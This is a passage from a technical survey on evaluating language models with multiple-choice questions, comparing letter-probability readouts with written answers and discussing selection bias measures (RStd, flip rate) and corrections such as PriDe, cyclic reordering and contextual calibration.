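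Weak instruction following explains some of the remaining mismatches. For every model except Mistral 7B v0.2, the mismatch rate on the opinion questions was lower with the high-constraint prompt than with the low-constraint one, but clear instructions did not eliminate mismatches. A considerable share of the mismatches were unrelated to refusals. Larger models mostly did better, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because such models follow the requested format more closely.

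### The same models after a different prompt ending

Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, compared methods on ten models, including some that Wang and colleagues tested. Their letter readout came after the words "The correct answer is", where an option letter is a natural next token. Subtracting their agreement rates from 100% gives mismatch rates on MMLU that can be set beside the earlier ones:

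| Model | Wang and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 15.1% (v0.1), 10.2% (v0.2) | 60.8% |

The lower rates for the two smaller Llama models suggest that many of their mismatches came from reading the letter probabilities at a point where the model would not yet have started its answer. The two studies also used different instructions and extraction methods, so the prompt ending may not be the only reason for the lower rates.

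Mistral shows the opposite pattern. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, its letter readout scored 36.2% on MMLU, 11 points below its written answers. Wang and colleagues got more than 51% with the letter readout on both versions of the model. The lower figure therefore probably results from a problem with the readout, such as comparing the wrong tokens, and is a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

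In the same comparison, similar mismatch rates came with very different gaps in accuracy. For Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, the labels differed on 18.6% of the questions, but the accuracies were close, at 40.0% for written answers and 41.3% for the letter readout. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TruthfulQA, the labels differed on 21.9% of the questions, and the accuracies were 55.6% and 35.8%. That gap of 19.8 points is nearly as large as the mismatch rate, so in almost every disagreement the written answer was right and the letter readout was wrong.

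Lyu and colleagues found that the two readouts disagreed more often for Llama 2 base models than for the chat versions, which suggests that conversational habits are not the only cause of disagreement. On MMLU, the letter readout agreed with the written answer on 69.3% of questions for the 7B base model and 81.4% for the chat version, with similar increases at the other two sizes. Tuning makes a model more likely to write a clear answer, and the prompt had already supplied an opening for the response. Mistral was again an exception, with slightly lower agreement after tuning.

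For all three Llama 2 chat models, full-answer scoring agreed with the model's written answers less often than letter scoring did. On TruthfulQA, the 7B model's written answers agreed with full-answer scoring 26.4% of the time and with letter scoring 82.9% of the time. Evaluators often call both methods "log-likelihood", which obscures this difference.

### Whether newer models still disagree

The models in these two studies are from 2023, and newer ones follow instructions better. Molfese and colleagues' comparison of tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters gives a rough update. Their kappas for the readout correspond to mismatch rates of about 19% when the model could reply freely and 4% when the prompt asked for a fixed format, assuming the four letters are equally common.

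Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) found similar accuracies with the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* tested whether telling a model that it was, for example, a woman or a refugee changed its score on 18 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions in each. The prompt asked for only the letter. For the likelihood version, they put each of the four letters in place of the answer, ran all four texts through the model, and averaged the log-probabilities over each text's tokens. Since the texts differed only in the letter, this ranks the options the same way as a next-token readout, as long as each letter is one token.

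Their results average 58.9% for written answers and 59.5% for likelihood across all subjects and the twelve persona descriptions. They report no mismatch rate for this experiment, so the number of individual disagreements is unknown.

The likelihood scores varied less between personas than the scores from written answers, with an average standard deviation of 0.013 against 0.020. Sorokovikova and colleagues take this as evidence that evaluating written answers is noisier. However, they generated each answer only once, at a temperature of 0.1. At temperature $T$, the model samples each token in proportion to $p^{1/T}$, so here the probabilities are raised to the tenth power. If only A and B are possible, the model writes A about 98% of the time when their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, but only 69% of the time when they are 0.52 and 0.48. Its answers to questions on which it was nearly undecided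 could therefore change from run to run, a source of variation that greedy decoding would have removed.

### A likelihood gap of twenty points

A much larger comparison seems to show that likelihood scoring badly underrates current models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. For the likelihood score, they appended each candidate answer to the prompt and chose the most probable sequence. They also had the models write answers under three prompts. The strict prompt allowed only "Final answer: X", the soft prompt asked for the same line at the end but allowed reasoning before it, and the free prompt didn't specify a format. The models wrote all answers with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,048 tokens.

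The average accuracies on the multiple-choice tests were:

| Test | Likelihood | Strict | Strict minus likelihood, in points | Soft | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.9% | 59.4% | 19.5 | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1% | 38.0% | 16.9 | 44.3% | 42.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.3% | 74.4% | 28.1 | 76.2% | 75.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 65.0% | 84.6% | 19.6 | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| GPQA | 25.9% | 32.3% | 6.4 | 31.8% | 28.8% |
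| TruthfulQA | 33.2% | 51.3% | 18.1 | 51.6% | 51.3% |

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that likelihood scoring severely limits the problem-solving ability that models show when they write. The strict column complicates this conclusion, because accuracy on MMLU rises by 19.5 points from likelihood scoring to strict writing, but by only another 2.6 when the model may reason. A model that writes only "Final answer: B" has no more room to work through the question than one scored by likelihood, so something other than reasoning must explain most of the gap.

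The most likely cause of the gap is that the likelihood score compared full answers rather than letters. When Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on MMLU, using probabilities for both readouts, accuracy averaged 40.1% for full answers and 63.6% for letters. The 39.9% and 59.4% here are close to those figures, although the models are different, so a letter readout might have closed most of the gap. The comparison is still a strong reason for caution about full-answer scoring of tuned models. Given the accuracy gap, the labels must have differed on at least 19.5% of the MMLU questions on average.

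The same experiments show how an extractor can create apparent disagreement. The researchers graded the written answers with a large language model, which agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 judgements. Simple pattern matching lowered the measured accuracy on MMLU by 27.9 points for Qwen3 32B and 21.6 points for Qwen3 14B, even though it found the "Final answer" line in nearly every reply. The errors came when the program compared the text on that line with the correct letter. A strict comparison could fail on a line such as "Final answer: B) partly complies". Anyone who compared a readout with labels from such a program could mistake these errors for disagreement between the readouts.

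The paper's remedy is a small grading model, an encoder with 210 million parameters that was trained on about a million graded replies. An encoder reads a whole text at once and does not generate any. Given a question, a reply and a reference answer, the model estimates the probability that the reply is correct. Its grades matched the large model's on 97.7% of multiple-choice replies, compared with 88.8% for the patterns, and it takes about 200 milliseconds per reply on a laptop processor. It grades replies only as right or wrong, so it can measure an accuracy gap but not a mismatch rate. It also cannot label the airport item, because it needs a reference answer.

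### The case for likelihood

Despite these results, some new benchmarks deliberately use likelihood. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) present 1,500 new questions in graduate-level computational mathematics, each with three options, in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*. They score open models by the length-normalised likelihood of the option texts. They argue that likelihood needs no parsing, gives the same score every time, and depends less on the order and phrasing of the options.

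Scoring by likelihood needs no parsing, but the evaluator has to choose a length correction and doesn't see the failures that a missing label would reveal. Parsing errors are easier to find because a person can read the replies. Wang and colleagues used a trained extractor that reduced these errors to about 1% on the opinion questions.

The second reason, that scores are deterministic, favors them over sampled answers but not over greedy decoding, which is also deterministic. Raimondi and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the closed models, whose probabilities they could not read. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, compares the first generated token with the most probable option letter. It makes this comparison only at temperatures above zero, because at zero the two methods give identical results. This holds as long as the model's first token is an option letter.

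Verma's experiments with different attention routines showed that greedy replies are not perfectly repeatable, so likelihood keeps a small advantage here. It is also useful with services that return probabilities but do not let the developer set the temperature. But a repeatable label can still be wrong. Many of the models in Khatun and Brown's study chose the same letter for almost every statement, and would have done so again on a second run.

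The third reason is only partly true. If the prompt lists the options, their order can affect likelihoods just as it affects written answers. Full-answer scores are also particularly sensitive to phrasing, as when GPT-3 scored "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

Raimondi and colleagues' results also show why mixing methods makes models hard to compare. Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, scored 89.4% by likelihood, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed one, scored 90.9% by written answers. That 1.5-point difference could easily come from the scoring, although the researchers read their results as evidence that open models are catching up with closed ones. Closed models lost points for breaking the required format, whereas open models could not produce an invalid answer. Closed models with built-in reasoning may also have worked through the problem before answering, which likelihood scoring did not let the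 open models do. Running the open models again with the closed models' prompt would show how much the method matters.

### Reading at the wrong position

A readout can fail on a current model because the probabilities it uses are for a part of the reply other than the answer. This happened when Guo and colleagues asked models to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer a quoted question correctly, choosing from five numbers. The combined probability of those five numbers had a median below one half in each of the nine tuned models, which ranged from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

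The researchers then looked for the cause by changing the prompt. The quoted question ended with an instruction to answer with a letter from A to D. When they deleted that line, the three Qwen3 models they tested stopped putting a letter first. For Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B, the cause was the chat template, which left out the space or line break before the reply, so the most probable token was often a blank. Adding a space made a digit the most probable token.

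A prefill beginning "Out of 100 such readers" raised the median probability of the options above one half in all nine models. It also made the forecasts better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For three Qwen3 models, the average area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.49 to 0.62, although the options and the renormalisation stayed the same. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

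Written forecasts did worse than the readout after the prefill, by 0.077 on average over four models. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages, so its forecasts were almost useless for telling the passages apart. The probabilities still varied between passages even when the most likely number stayed the same. A mismatch therefore does not show that the written answer is better, and the choice of readout depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

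A prefill does not always move the readout to a suitable position. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) had models choose a number from a range and measured the total probability of replies that consisted only of a valid number. For the range up to 30, this probability varied from 0.211 to almost 1 across the pairs of instruction-tuned model and prompt kept for analysis. Pairs excluded for falling below the 0.10 cut-off went down to 0.002. Mistral 7B Instruct with a prefill stayed below 0.0001 for every range.

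### No room to reason

On a hard question, a readout can also differ from a written answer because the model has not yet worked the problem out. The letters may then have nearly all the probability, but the most probable letter may still be wrong. *BERT-as-a-Judge* helps to isolate this effect by comparing strict and soft prompts, which both produce written answers but differ in whether the model may reason first. Allowing reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.3 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 0.3 on ARC-Easy. On GSM8K, where the model has to calculate a number, it raised accuracy from 43.1% to 73.6%.

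An evaluator can separate the two effects by collecting a third label for each item. Besides the plain readout and the answer written after reasoning, the model gives a short answer, in which it must write the label at once. If the plain and reasoned labels differ, the short label must differ from at least one of them, which gives:

$$m(\text{plain}, \text{reasoned}) \le m(\text{plain}, \text{short}) + m(\text{short}, \text{reasoned})$$

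The first term on the right mainly reflects where the evaluator read the probabilities, and the second mainly reflects the reasoning. Suppose the plain and short labels differ on 24% of items, and the short and reasoned labels differ on 5%. Most of the disagreement then comes from the reading position, and a prefill or a clearer instruction may be enough. If the figures are reversed, a prefill will not help much, because the model still has to give the label before it has reasoned.

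Refusals need to be counted separately in this test because a model may refuse in one condition and answer in another. In the airport example, a short answer of C would suggest that the plain readout's A came from reading the letters' probabilities when the model was about to write "Sure". A short answer of A would suggest that the model changed from one wrong label to another while reasoning.

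## Option order and letter preference

The readout and the written answer can agree on a label that would change if the evaluator listed the options in another order. If the labelling model in the airport example tends to choose A, the evaluator will count too few refusals when "complies" is option A and too many when "refuses" is. This tendency is called selection bias, a preference for an option because of its letter or position rather than its content.

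Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found letter preference in 20 models. They moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter and measured accuracy again. They took the open models' answers from next-token probabilities and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from the first token it wrote.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
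|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA 30B favours option A. It scores 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo with the options in their original order, but above it when every correct answer is at A. Falcon 40B Instruct favours D. Models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, showed no common pattern, so an evaluator has to measure the bias for each model.

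### RStd and flip rate

Zheng and colleagues measure selection bias by comparing recalls. The recall $r_k$ is the share of questions with the correct option at position $k$ that the model answers correctly. RStd is the standard deviation of these recalls over the $K$ positions, where $\bar{r}$ is their mean:

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k - \bar{r})^2}$$

Counting how often the model picks each letter is simpler, but the counts can be uneven without any bias if the test has more correct answers at C than at A.

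The flip rate is the share of questions on which the content of the model's answer changes with the order of the options. To measure it, the evaluator asks each question in several orders, usually the $K$ rotations of the list. A model that always answers A flips on every question, because A stands for a different option in each rotation.

Three invented models show how far the two measures can diverge. RStd is in percentage points:

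| Behaviour | Recall at A, B, C, D | RStd | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 43.3 | 100% |
| Sticks to one letter per question in every order, with each letter equally common | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 100% |
| Never changes its choice, but finds the questions with answer D harder | 90%, 90%, 90%, 40% | 21.7 | 0% |

The second model's answers don't depend on content, yet its RStd is perfect because its preferences for different letters cancel out. The third model ignores order, but its RStd is high because the recalls come from a single order, so each position's recall is based on different questions. If the evaluator calculates the recalls over all rotations, every question counts once at every position, and this model's RStd falls to zero.

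Over a full set of rotations, the two measures are linked exactly, as Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove. A question on which the model never changes its choice is either right at all positions or wrong at all of them, so it adds the same amount to every recall. Let $S$ be the share of questions that are always right, $F$ the flip rate, and $h_k$ the accuracy on the flipping questions when the correct option is at position $k$. Then:

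$$r_k = S + F h_k \qquad\qquad \text{RStd} = F \times \text{SD}(h)$$

RStd therefore depends on both how often answers change and how strongly the changing answers favour particular positions. A fall in RStd does not show which of the two has improved.

The flip rate can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but it depends on accuracy. If a model's answer to a question flips, the model is wrong in at least one of the $K$ orders, so a model that averages 95% on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. Across 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy, and the association remained where this limit had no effect. In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) also found that existing scores are strongly linked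 to how often answers change, even when computed from a single version of the prompt.

### Telling a letter from a position

In an ordinary list A always comes first, so a preference for the letter A produces the same answers as a preference for the first option. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose A and B eight times each, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions. D was also the last option, so a single order could not separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the position. The developers asked each question with the options in three orders and took a majority vote, which corrected two answers on their development set. The vote works against both preferences but doesn't identify the cause of the uneven counts.

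Zheng and colleagues separated letter preference from position preference with two experiments. In the first, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. If the bias came only from position, the model's recalls for the four letters should even out. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the option texts, so only a position preference could remain. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, RStd was 5.5 with the normal list, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. The researchers concluded that preference for a letter token is a main cause of selection bias and that preference for a position is weaker and less regular.

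The conclusion fits GPT-3.5 Turbo better than some of the other models. LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and RStd rose slightly for two Llama 2 models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which may mean the two preferences had partly cancelled each other before. Removing the letters also changed the scoring of the open models from a letter readout to length-normalised full-answer scoring, so the drop in RStd may not come from the missing letters alone.

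Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, attribute order effects to position, but they always moved the option texts under fixed letters, so a preference for certain letters would also explain their results. They used the known right answers to look for the orders that gave the best and worst results. GPT-4's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, was 84.3% in the original order and ranged from 71.7% to 94.6%. InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of abstract algebra questions ranged from 2% to 72%. No single reshuffling of a test would produce these extremes, and by the same method a model that always answered A would range from 0% to 100%.

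More usefully, they conjecture that order matters when a model is undecided between two or three leading options, and that position then determines which one it picks, in a way that depends on the question. They asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. This is weak evidence because they don't report how often the models answered yes for the other questions. Ok and colleagues provide better evidence that uncertainty plays a role. In their data, flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, even among questions that the model got wrong in every order.

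### Averaging over reordered lists

An evaluator can correct for both preferences without separating them. In cyclic reordering, the evaluator gives the model each item $K$ times, moving the options along one place each time, so that every option text appears once beside every letter. The evaluator then averages each text's probabilities and picks the text with the highest average. If the service returns no probabilities, the evaluator can take a majority vote over the $K$ answers instead.

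With two options, the calculation fits in a small table. The probabilities are invented:

| Order | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A is "complies", B is "refuses" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A is "refuses", B is "complies" | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The model chooses A in both orders. "Complies" receives 0.70 and 0.40, an average of 0.55, and "refuses" receives 0.30 and 0.60, an average of 0.45. The corrected label is "complies", by a margin of 0.10 instead of the 0.40 in the first order.

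The method assumes that the effects of letter and position average out over the rotations. Trying every order would be more thorough, but with four options that means 24 orders instead of four. Zheng and colleagues got similar results with other sets of orders in which each option's text appeared once with each letter.

### Estimating a preference and dividing it out

Four runs per item is still expensive, and Zheng and colleagues designed a method called PriDe to avoid most of the cost. PriDe treats each observed probability as the product of two factors, the model's prior preference for the letter and its belief in the option's content, rescaled to add up to one. It works in four steps:

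1. Take a small random sample of the items, for example 5%, and run each of them in all $K$ rotations.
2. For each sampled item, average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations and apply softmax. The result is that item's prior over letters.
3. Average the priors of the sampled items into one global prior.
4. Run every other item once, divide its letter probabilities by the global prior, and renormalise.

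If $p_s(k)$ is the probability of letter $k$ in rotation $s$, step 2 is:

$$\text{prior}(k) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{K} \sum_{s=1}^{K} \log p_s(k)\right)$$

The average isolates the preference for each letter because every letter appears beside every option text exactly once, so the texts contribute equally to each letter's total. The method doesn't require known answers. In the two-option table, the prior is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. Dividing the probabilities in the first order by this prior gives "complies" a probability of about 0.56, close to the cyclic average.

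For the airport item, suppose that the global prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter:

| Label | Readout | Prior | Readout ÷ prior | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (complies) | 0.48 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| B (partly complies) | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| C (refuses) | 0.36 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| D (unclear) | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The correction changes the label from A to C. If the definitions count partial compliance separately, the correct label is B, so both are wrong. The correction removes a preference for a letter, but it can't recover B if the model's underlying classification never favored it. It also leaves the label mass unchanged, so the result still doesn't show the 0.70 probability for "Sure".

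PriDe assumes that one prior fits all items. If the preference varies from question to question, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka propose, a global prior can only correct the average preference. Zheng and colleagues found that priors estimated on one group of MMLU subjects worked reasonably well on other groups and on ARC-Challenge, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. They recommend re-estimating the prior when the material changes.

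### Calibrating with an empty input

An older correction, contextual calibration, estimates the preference from a text with no content. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for GPT-3. The method keeps the whole prompt, including the solved examples, but replaces the text to be classified with "N/A". In a film-review prompt with two examples, GPT-3 then gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The correction divides later probabilities by those measured with "N/A" and rescales the results to sum to 1. A review with 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative" would become 0.48 and 0.52, changing its label to "Negative".

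Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. The method improved the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points. It needs only a few extra runs for the whole dataset, and it can correct a preference for a label word as well as for a letter.

It assumes that an input without content should get equal probabilities for all labels. This is wrong for the airport task, where "unclear" is a sensible answer if "N/A" replaces both the user's question and the chatbot's reply. D would therefore get a high prior, and the correction would steer the model away from D on real items. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports a similar failure in tasks about whether one text follows from another. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts match, and the model leans towards "entailment". *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*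 (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's unlabelled texts and averages over several draws. This brings the vocabulary closer to the real inputs, but a model could still reasonably call a jumble of words "unclear".

Newer results count against using contextual calibration for lettered knowledge questions. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with two solved examples in the prompt. On four groups of MMLU subjects, it lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points for the base model and by 0.3 to 1.7 points for the tuned model, and it made the choice of letters more uneven in every case. It did raise the base model's accuracy by 11.8 points on a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

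Their own method subtracts each label's average log-probability over about 100 calibration questions. They choose the questions so that every label is correct equally often, which requires known answers. This balance is essential in text classification. If 80% of the chatbot's replies comply, A has a high average because it is usually the correct label, and subtracting that average would turn correct labels into wrong ones. PriDe avoids this problem because it moves the label texts between the letters.

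Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a correction estimated in one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Only 21.9% of transfers to another dataset met this standard, and only 10.4% of transfers to another model or prompt format did. These results are a good reason to estimate any correction again after changing the prompt. They don't refute the transfer between subjects that Zheng and colleagues observed, because the standard is strict and Bhatt and Ivanova's averages include some effects of the questions themselves, which PriDe's rotations remove.

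### Comparing the corrections

For 1,000 items with four options, the methods need these numbers of runs:

| Method | Runs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic reordering | 4,000 | Letter and position effects average out over the rotations |
| Original order plus its reversal | 2,000 | The two orders have opposite effects |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1,150 | One letter prior fits every item |
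| Contextual calibration with three empty inputs | 1,003 | An empty input deserves equal probabilities |

Ok and colleagues compared dividing by a letter prior with the reversal method, which multiplies an option text's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. Both corrections roughly halved the variation in accuracy across the letters that hold the correct answer, so they would look equally good on a measure such as RStd. But the reversal method removed about a third of the flips, while dividing by a prior removed almost none. Dividing by a prior shifts the probabilities of every question in the same direction, and it mainly spreads the changing answers more evenly across the letters.

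A model can flip less often without answering more questions correctly. Some of the reduction in flips from the reversal method came from questions where the model settled on the same wrong option in every order. Dividing by a prior and then applying the reversal method reduced both the flips and the preference for particular letters.

### Whether written answers are more stable

All of these corrections start from the next-token distribution. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked whether they would be unnecessary if the model wrote out its answer instead. The paper shares several researchers and models with *My Answer is C*, which came out two months earlier. The researchers told four chat models to answer MMLU questions with only a single letter, and used a fine-tuned Mistral model to extract the answers from the text.

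To measure stability, the researchers changed each question several times and calculated the entropy of the answers. If $P(a)$ is the share of runs that gave answer $a$, then:

$$H = -\sum_{a} P(a) \log_2 P(a)$$

The entropy is 0 if the answer never changes, 0.81 if one run in four differs, and 1 if the runs are split evenly between two answers. The last two columns give the average entropy when the researchers swapped the options:

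| Model | Mismatch rate | Entropy, readout | Entropy, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were clearly more stable for the Gemma and Llama models and no more stable for Mistral. Typing errors and swapped words in the question gave the same pattern with smaller differences. When the researchers also added the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I do not know", the readout changed on up to nearly 70% of the questions for the Llama and Gemma models, far more than the written answers did.

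For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, whose mismatch rates exceeded 50%, the written answers had a lower RStd and a higher accuracy than the readout even after PriDe. Gemma's written answers scored 50.8%, compared with 30.2% for its uncorrected readout. For Mistral, PriDe reduced the readout's bias further, and written answers offered no advantage. This fits how PriDe works, since it adjusts the balance between letters but can't turn a poor readout into the answer the model would write. Llama 2 opens its replies with a space and Gemma usually opens with "Answer:", so Wang and colleagues also read the probabilities at later tokens. This made the readout slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

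Four models from 2023 and early 2024 are too few to establish a general threshold of 50%. RStd can also be misleading. In the study, Llama 2 7B refused every question on moral scenarios, so its written answers had zero recall at every position and therefore a perfect RStd of zero.

### Order effects in newer models

Large models have become less sensitive to the position of the correct answer, but it still affects them. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the answer-moving test on MMLU with written answers. When the models answered directly, without examples, the difference between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.8 for Qwen3-32B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Larger models were generally less sensitive, but not always, since Qwen3-235B had a difference of 12.1 points. Asking the models to think step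 by step reduced the difference to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2.

The English results do not hold in other languages. Even with step-by-step reasoning, the difference for GPT-5.2 was 20.8 points in Chinese, and the difference for Qwen3-32B was 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic. An evaluator who labels texts in several languages should test option order in each.

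Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune to position bias. That holds for overall accuracy at each position, where changes in individual answers can cancel out, as they did for the invented model that kept one letter per question. Results from other studies of reasoning are mixed. In the MMLU experiments by Zheng and colleagues, reasoning lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's RStd only from 5.5 to 4.5. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies choices with no correct answer. When the models explained themselves before choosing, the estimated position bias of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and Qwen3 8B's bias changed direction.

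Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured accuracy, flip rate and RStd together. They tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and on all 1,172 ARC-Challenge test questions. The models wrote their answers at temperature zero, and the researchers computed both order measures over all rotations. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for a direct answer and the one after it for an answer with brief reasoning:

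| Test and model | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% → 89.1% | 20.3% → 13.1% | 2.02 → 0.61 |
| MMLU, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% → 86.8% | 22.5% → 21.3% | 0.42 → 0.68 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% → 75.3% | 31.2% → 33.8% | 2.29 → 3.59 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% → 65.6% | 54.7% → 53.3% | 5.56 → 0.81 |
| ARC, GPT-4.1 mini | 95.8% → 96.2% | 6.1% → 3.8% | 0.18 → 0.13 |
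| ARC, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.5% → 94.3% | 8.4% → 11.0% | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| ARC, Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% → 91.0% | 14.2% → 14.9% | 0.89 → 2.12 |
| ARC, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2% → 83.6% | 30.0% → 31.2% | 2.26 → 1.36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest direct RStd on MMLU, at 0.42, yet its answer depended on the option order for more than a fifth of the questions. For Llama on MMLU, reasoning removed most of the RStd but did not significantly change the flip rate. Dividing RStd by the flip rate, as the identity proved by Ok and colleagues allows, shows that the spread of accuracy on the flipping questions fell from about 10 points to 1.5, so Llama's changes of answer no longer favoured particular positions.

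Some of those changes would occur even if the options stayed in the same order. On a subset of 100 MMLU questions, Hanna and Feng sent each request four times without moving the options. Llama gave the same answer all four times on 90 questions when it answered directly, but on 73 when it reasoned first. If 27% of answers vary without reordering, a flip rate of 53% overstates the effect of order. Reasoning may have reduced that effect while adding random variation. An evaluator can check this by repeating the original order as many times as there are reordered versions.

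Combining reasoning with a majority vote over the rotations gave the highest accuracy of any method tested in seven of the eight pairs of model and test. On MMLU, Llama reached 70.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 90.3%. This combination needs four requests per question, each with a longer reply.

### Hiding the options from the model

Order cannot influence an answer that the model writes before it sees the options, but something still has to match that answer to one of them. Hanna and Feng separated these two stages in a two-by-two test. The model wrote a short answer with the options either hidden or visible, and then either the same language model or a text-similarity program matched the answer to an option. The program looked for identical text, then for one text contained in the other, and finally compared embeddings of the texts. Neither matcher knew the correct answer. On MMLU, the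 accuracy and flip rate were:

| Model | Hidden, language model | Hidden, similarity | Visible, language model | Visible, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.6%, 12.6% | 46.7%, 0% | 84.2%, 16.8% | 83.4%, 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1%, 16.5% | 44.7%, 0% | 83.0%, 20.6% | 86.2%, 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.5%, 31.8% | 40.7%, 0% | 73.3%, 31.8% | 59.2%, 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4%, 49.4% | 37.4%, 0% | 63.1%, 53.8% | 59.0%, 51.6% |

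Hiding the options from the model and using the similarity program to match its written answers to them gave a flip rate of zero, but by far the worst accuracy. Option order does not affect the program, but it is poor at matching answers worded differently from the options. It found no match for 155 of GPT-4.1 mini's 1,140 answers, and only 54% of the rest were right. When the models were shown the options and could repeat their wording, the program worked well for three of the four, but it still failed to match 219 of Qwen2.5 7B's answers.

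When the options were hidden and a language model matched the written answer to an option, the researchers reused one written answer for every order. All the flips in that column therefore come from the matching stage, where the language model is again given a lettered list. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, this two-stage method lowered the flip rate by 7.6 points and RStd by 1.6 without a significant change in accuracy. For Llama on ARC-Challenge, it raised the flip rate by 6.3 points and lowered accuracy by 7.3. The second stage helps only if the matcher is less sensitive to order than the model was when it answered directly.

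### Options that refer to other options

Hanna and Feng also had the models rate each option separately from 0 to 100 and picked the option with the highest rating. The options were never listed together, so position could not affect the ratings. RStd for GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU was still 3.20 when they computed it from the original order.

The low recall at D came largely from options such as "all of the above", which almost always come last. Such an option was the correct answer to 41 of the MMLU questions, and it was at D in 37 of them. When the model rates each option alone, it can't see the statements that such an option refers to. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 77.4% on questions with the answer at D, compared with 83.5% to 86.6% at the other letters. Excluding the questions whose correct answer was of this kind raised its accuracy at D to 82.6%.

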